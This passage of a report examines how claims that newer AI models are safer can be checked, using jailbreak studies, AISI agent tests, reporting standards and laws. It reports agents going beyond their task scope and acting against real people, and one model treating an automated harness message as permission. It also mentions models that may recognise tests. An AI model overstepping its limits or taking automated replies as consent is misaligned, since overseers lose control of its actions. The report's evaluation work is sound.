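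The study also gives a real example of how testing a new model only on its predecessor's failures can mislead. Attacks developed against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2 and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A developer that ran only those attacks would have reported a reduction of about two-thirds. When attacks were developed against each model separately, the success rate was 14.7 percentage points higher on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2.

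The cause of Gemma 3's decline is unknown. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the change in architecture may have disrupted earlier safety training. But the models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and Google may have changed its training data or methods. The overall rate also combines topics with very different results. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the success rate of attacks about cybercrime fell from 83% to 2%, while the rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%.

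Independent researchers also revise their results. In the first version of the paper, Mitra counted every response that was not a refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times higher. That version also reported p-values of about 0.03, which came from a software error. The corrected paper, from November 2026, withdraws the p-values and prints the old measure beside the new one. The order of the four models is the same on both measures.

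### The API, the chat product and the software around a model

Some outside testers query a model through its API, which gives software direct access to the model, and others use the chat product. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 2025. It classed 52 of GPT-4o's responses as harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. OpenAI replied that the group had used the API instead of ChatGPT, which has additional safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements it had made to ChatGPT in early October.

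OpenAI's reply is a good reason not to apply the rates to ChatGPT users. Readers can't correct the rates with a fixed adjustment, because the independent sycophancy tests found that the gap between the API and ChatGPT varies by model. The reply does not explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o if the group tested both through the API. But the increase of 11 responses may be due to chance. It would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two models differed on no more than 25 of the 120 prompts.

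Agents run inside software, often called a harness, that passes on their tool calls and replies to them when no person is present. In AISI's test, the harness answered every question with the same automatic message, telling the model to continue and use its best judgement. On the ten most prone scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra treated the automatic message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

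All three models ran in the same harness, but the automatic message could influence only Astra. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks but could not have prevented Sol's, because Sol never asked. Astra's lead in attacks might therefore be smaller in supervised work. AISI's result is more relevant to unattended work, where such automatic messages are common.

### Limits of outside testing

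Outside testers depend on the access a developer gives them. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, which left its comparison incomplete. Testers may also receive a version of a model that differs slightly from the released one, as Apollo did.

AISI ran both its test of scope and its test of hacking ability without the released product's safeguards. This is the right choice for comparing models, but the results overstate what an ordinary user could make the product do. Neither test measures whether the safeguards would stop the older and newer models equally often.

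Testers also make mistakes when they build test environments. In the test of hacking ability, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security. An error that affects every model can still distort a comparison, because a more capable model is more likely to notice and use it. Limits on the length of a run can also distort a comparison. In other work, AISI found that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast models seem to be improving.

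Coverage is the hardest limit to overcome, because AISI based its scenarios on recent incidents, including one of its own in which agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine test. Such scenarios work well for checking whether a known fault persists, but they are unlikely to reveal a fault that no earlier model had. AISI also wrote scenarios without the opening summary of failed work and selected those in which Sol often misbehaved. Astra misbehaved in these too, but Souly and colleagues warn against comparing the rates with those from the main test.

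## Reporting standards, audits and legal duties

Outside testers can check some improvement claims, but most readers depend on what the developer discloses. Since 2025, several groups have proposed standards for that disclosure. None of these standards requires developers to rerun the previous model, which is the most useful step for supporting an improvement claim. Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish results and do little to make those results comparable.

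### What the standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) proposes a checklist covering who ran a test, their access to the model, their conflicts of interest and any review of their work. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes a short summary sheet for general-purpose models. Evaluation Cards, a separate project by Reuel and colleagues, automatically collects published results and flags missing information.

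| Information | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of test items | Required | Absent from the example cards | Not among the basic settings checked | Left to other guidance |
| Confidence intervals or similar | Required | Absent from the example cards | Comparisons ignore sampling error | Left to other guidance |
| Rerun of the previous model | No | No | No | No |
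| Changes to the test | Only departures from an outside designer's method | No | Flags differences in settings between reports | Changes that would make the results outdated |
| Access to prompts | One example item, which may be redacted | The prompts used | Prompt template, if published | Left to other guidance |

STREAM has the strictest statistical rules. To get partial credit, a developer must report the number of items and a measure of uncertainty. Full credit also requires the number of test runs. The developer must put this information in the model's own report and gets no credit for details found only in the test's original paper.

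STREAM requires developers to disclose and justify any departure from the method that a test's outside designer recommends. This leaves a gap that matters for claims of improvement, because the rule doesn't apply to tests that developers design themselves. OpenAI designs its own disallowed-content tests, so even if STREAM covered that subject, this rule would not require OpenAI to disclose that it had changed the prompts since the last card.

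STREAM favours comparing models with human experts. This helps show whether a model is dangerous, but not whether it is safer than its predecessor. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that comparing each model only with other models can hide a worrying absolute level of ability, because the comparison models keep getting more capable. Comparing failure rates this way has the same problem, because a model can fail less often than its predecessor and still fail too often. Staufer and colleagues mention calls for reports to explain how meaningful the differences between new and older models are, but leave this out of their checklist.

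The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, issued draft guidelines for automated benchmark tests in January 2026. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until 31 March. It describes its practices as voluntary, so a developer could omit sample sizes, intervals, reruns, changes or prompts without breaking a rule. A growing share of improvement claims concern AI agents, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports findings on their reliability.

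A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, has a narrower scope. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of agents and adversarial testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It therefore doesn't cover claims that a model has improved, since these are interpretations of results. Many of the claims in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards also fall under the other exclusions because they concern refusals, jailbreaks or agents.

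### How much developers disclose

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM, so the results show ordinary practice rather than compliance. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and none met the other seven. (The total is below 28, presumably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.)

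Reporting on individual tests was worse. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met five of 19. For a virology test that all three companies used, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. None of the reports included an example question or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion.

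The virology test also shows how the choice of method can hide a change between models. OpenAI disclosed that it used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, though the questions were slightly different. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. A reader of OpenAI's card could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in a potentially dangerous field.

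Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to early 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for acknowledging limitations (1.30) and describing what the test covered (1.25), and lowest for the auditors' access and resources (0.35) and for conflicts of interest, selection and payment (0.15). Scores also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its results outdated, such as further training of the model.

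In the much larger collection by Reuel and colleagues, a developer's score can rarely be compared with an independent one, because only the developer or only outsiders had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. In 180 combinations that both had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, and outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of them. Some of these gaps may come from how the project gathers data, since automated converters and leaderboards can omit details that a developer published elsewhere.

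Even people documenting a single model run into missing information. When Dhar and colleagues filled in an example card for the open model Qwen3-4B-Base, they had no safety test to list and entered "N.A" as the metric for six of 11 capability tests.

These measurements involve judgement. The STREAM comparison's three authors had all helped write the standard, although they invited the companies to dispute the assessments before publication. They looked at only three reports, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

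### Ways to check a private test

Developers often have good reasons to keep prompts private. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's confirmation in the model report. This requires little extra work, but a body that has only read about a test cannot confirm the result.

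An outside auditor could provide a stronger check by holding the test items and running both models, so that the developer can't remove awkward items or train on the test beforehand. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar programme that NIST is building, which tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

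This is also the most expensive option, because somebody has to pay experts to write the items, maintain them and replace them after use. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could keep the prompts for training. A contract can forbid this. Running the model on the auditor's machines would prevent it but create a risk that someone steals the model. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that selects and pays them. Only three of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts.

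A cheaper safeguard is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A developer could use it as follows:

1. Before the test, it puts the prompts, grading instructions, settings and exact model versions into one file, along with a long random number.
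2. It publishes the file's hash, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses.
3. It runs the test on both models and publishes the results.
4. It later gives the file to an auditor, or publishes it once the test is retired. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches.

Publishing a hash of the test file takes almost no effort and proves that the developer did not change the file afterwards, but not that the prompts were fair, that the developer kept them out of training or that it reported the scores honestly. A developer could also publish hashes for ten tests and mention only the one with the best result. Preventing this requires a public register where developers must eventually post a result for every hash. Even then, a developer could try out a test before registering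 it.

Releasing a random sample of items lets outsiders judge the quality of the prompts. The developer should include both models' answers and the grader's verdicts. Someone other than the developer must draw the sample after the test is final, or the developer could choose its best items. If the developer publishes a separate hash for each item, outsiders can also confirm that the released items belong to the original set.

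A sample is likely to reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If a fraction f of the items have a defect, such as a wrong verdict, the chance that a sample of k items contains none of them is about (1 − f)ᵏ. A sample of 30 items would miss a defect affecting 10% of the test only 4% of the time, but it would miss one affecting 1% of the test 74% of the time. Releasing 30 items from a 300-item test also makes a tenth of the test public and shows other developers and attackers what the remaining items are like.

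A developer can also freeze a test set and run it on several generations of models. It must keep the grader and settings unchanged, which may mean preserving a grading model it would otherwise retire. Running the set takes few resources, and the results form a continuous series. But a frozen set eventually saturates, and policy changes can make its verdicts obsolete. If the developer uses the scores to choose between training snapshots, it also gradually fits its models to the test, even without training on the prompts.

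Testing both models on a second set of new prompts can show whether an improvement is specific to the frozen set. Suppose a new model fails on 2% of the frozen set, compared with 10% for its predecessor. If the rates on new prompts of the same kind are 8% and 10%, most of the apparent gain is specific to the frozen set. A developer that can't keep one set indefinitely can get a similar check by running the old and new tests on the same models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

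### What the law requires

A duty to publish results is different from a duty to make them comparable. OpenAI published two very different hate scores for GPT-5.5, one in April 2026 and one in July, and both would satisfy a duty to publish. A duty to make results comparable would also have required OpenAI to explain the change.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes the most capable models, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model. In the code's third draft, from March 2025, Staufer and colleagues found requirements to describe the auditors' expertise and the scope, methods and resources of tests, but none for the report to disclose auditors' conflicts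 of interest or provide a channel for outside review.

The final code of July 2025 adds a requirement that developers that sign it give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. The public does not receive these samples, so readers of system cards cannot use them.

The code comes closest to a rule on comparability when a developer seeks lighter duties on the grounds that a new model is at least as safe as an older "safe reference model". Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant tests of dangerous abilities, within a negligible margin of error. This comparison covers what the models can do, so it would not help a reader check whether a model had become less sycophantic or more honest about broken tools.

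Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a misleading claim that a new model poses less of this risk than its predecessor could be illegal. However, the act does not require developers to use a common test or retest the previous model.

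California's act defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Most claims about flattery, health answers or hateful text therefore fall outside the definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can inspect records that the public never sees, including test items and the results of older models. But an audit helps verify a claimed improvement only if the auditor compares the older results with the new ones or reruns the tests, rather than just checking that the company followed its own procedures. Annual audits are also infrequent compared with releases. OpenAI alone published at least five system cards between March and September 2026.

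Rules on testers' independence are less common than rules requiring tests. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies in early 2025. Only eight required or recommended disclosing matters such as auditors' conflicts of interest, and only two covered auditors' access and resources.

### Requirements for claims of different strength

The evidence a developer needs depends on how much it claims. The list below combines parts of the published standards with the methods that worked best in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards. Each item adds to the ones above it.

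| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Lower on this test" | Failures and number of items for both models; the same items, grader and settings; exact model versions; a confidence interval for the difference; any changes to the test since the last card |
| "Better at this kind of task" | New items that the developer did not use in training or select from either model's failures; human checks of the grader on both models' answers; results for related behaviours, including any that got worse |
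| "Less common in real use" | Replayed or live conversations; both rates, with the number of violations found; the safeguards in place; a check after release |
| "Fixed" | A maximum failure rate chosen in advance; an upper confidence limit below it; new variations of the situation, some written by outsiders; evidence that the model was not merely recognising tests; independent verification; repeat tests of later versions |

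The first row is the minimum for any comparison. STREAM already requires sample sizes, uncertainty and model versions, and Evaluation Cards flags missing settings. The requirement to rerun the older model comes from developers' own practice. A developer that cannot meet this minimum can still publish the two scores, but it should not present the difference as an improvement.

The second row distinguishes a better score from better behaviour. To show that behaviour has improved, the developer needs to test the model in new situations, because a model trained to report a disabled search tool may still hide other failures. The developer should also report results for related behaviours, since training against one fault can cause another.

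Results on hard prompts are not enough to support a claim about real use. If data from live use later contradict the results of a replay, the developer should correct its claim.

"Fixed" needs a definition, since no finite test can show that a fault never occurs. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a fault counts as fixed if it occurs in fewer than 0.1% of relevant replies. With 95% confidence, it needs this many independent replies:

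| Failures found | Replies needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

Under this definition, a fall from 10% to 0.5% is a large improvement but not a fix. The developer must choose the limit according to the harm, because one failure in 1,000 may be acceptable for excessive praise but not for deleting a user's files. Under a related criterion in STREAM, a developer states what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this beforehand.

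A claim that a fault is fixed should also apply to a named version and expire when the developer substantially changes the model. Audit Cards covers this with a question about what would make an evaluation outdated. If the fault returns, users need a way to report it. Dhar and colleagues propose that developers name a team to handle challenges, publish deadlines for responses and correct their reports when a challenge succeeds.

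### Objections to stricter requirements

The cost of stricter requirements varies widely. Running an older model on an automated test of 1,000 prompts adds only 1,000 responses, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of their criteria. Human grading, long agent tasks and outside audits cost far more. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting may be hard for small organisations, and Dhar and colleagues want to avoid tests that demand excessive computing power. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have made little use of documentation they must fill in by hand, so their system extracts it automatically. A graded list limits the burden, because a developer that can't afford to gather the evidence for "fixed" can make a weaker claim.

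Disclosure can also leak a test, which is a strong reason not to publish a whole private test set but a weak reason to withhold its size, its change history or a single example. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example carries much less risk of contaminating training data than publishing the full test, and that developers can redact dangerous details such as a pathogen's name.

Stricter requirements could delay releases, including releases of safer models. McCaslin and colleagues report that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a launch, and STREAM includes a criterion for disclosing how long they had. A developer can do some of the work earlier by finalizing the test and running the old model on it before the new one is ready. If the remaining checks take too long, the developer can release the model on schedule and wait to claim an improvement.

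A more fundamental objection is that readers may mistake a complete report for a good test. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations in it are highly flawed. Under the scoring rules of Staufer and colleagues, a report can earn full marks for review by disclosing that nobody reviewed the evaluation and justifying the lack of review. The disclosure helps a critical reader find the flaw, but a regulator or customer who looks only at the total score could miss it.

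Making results comparable doesn't solve this problem either. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Regulators had a standard test with comparable results, but the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory.
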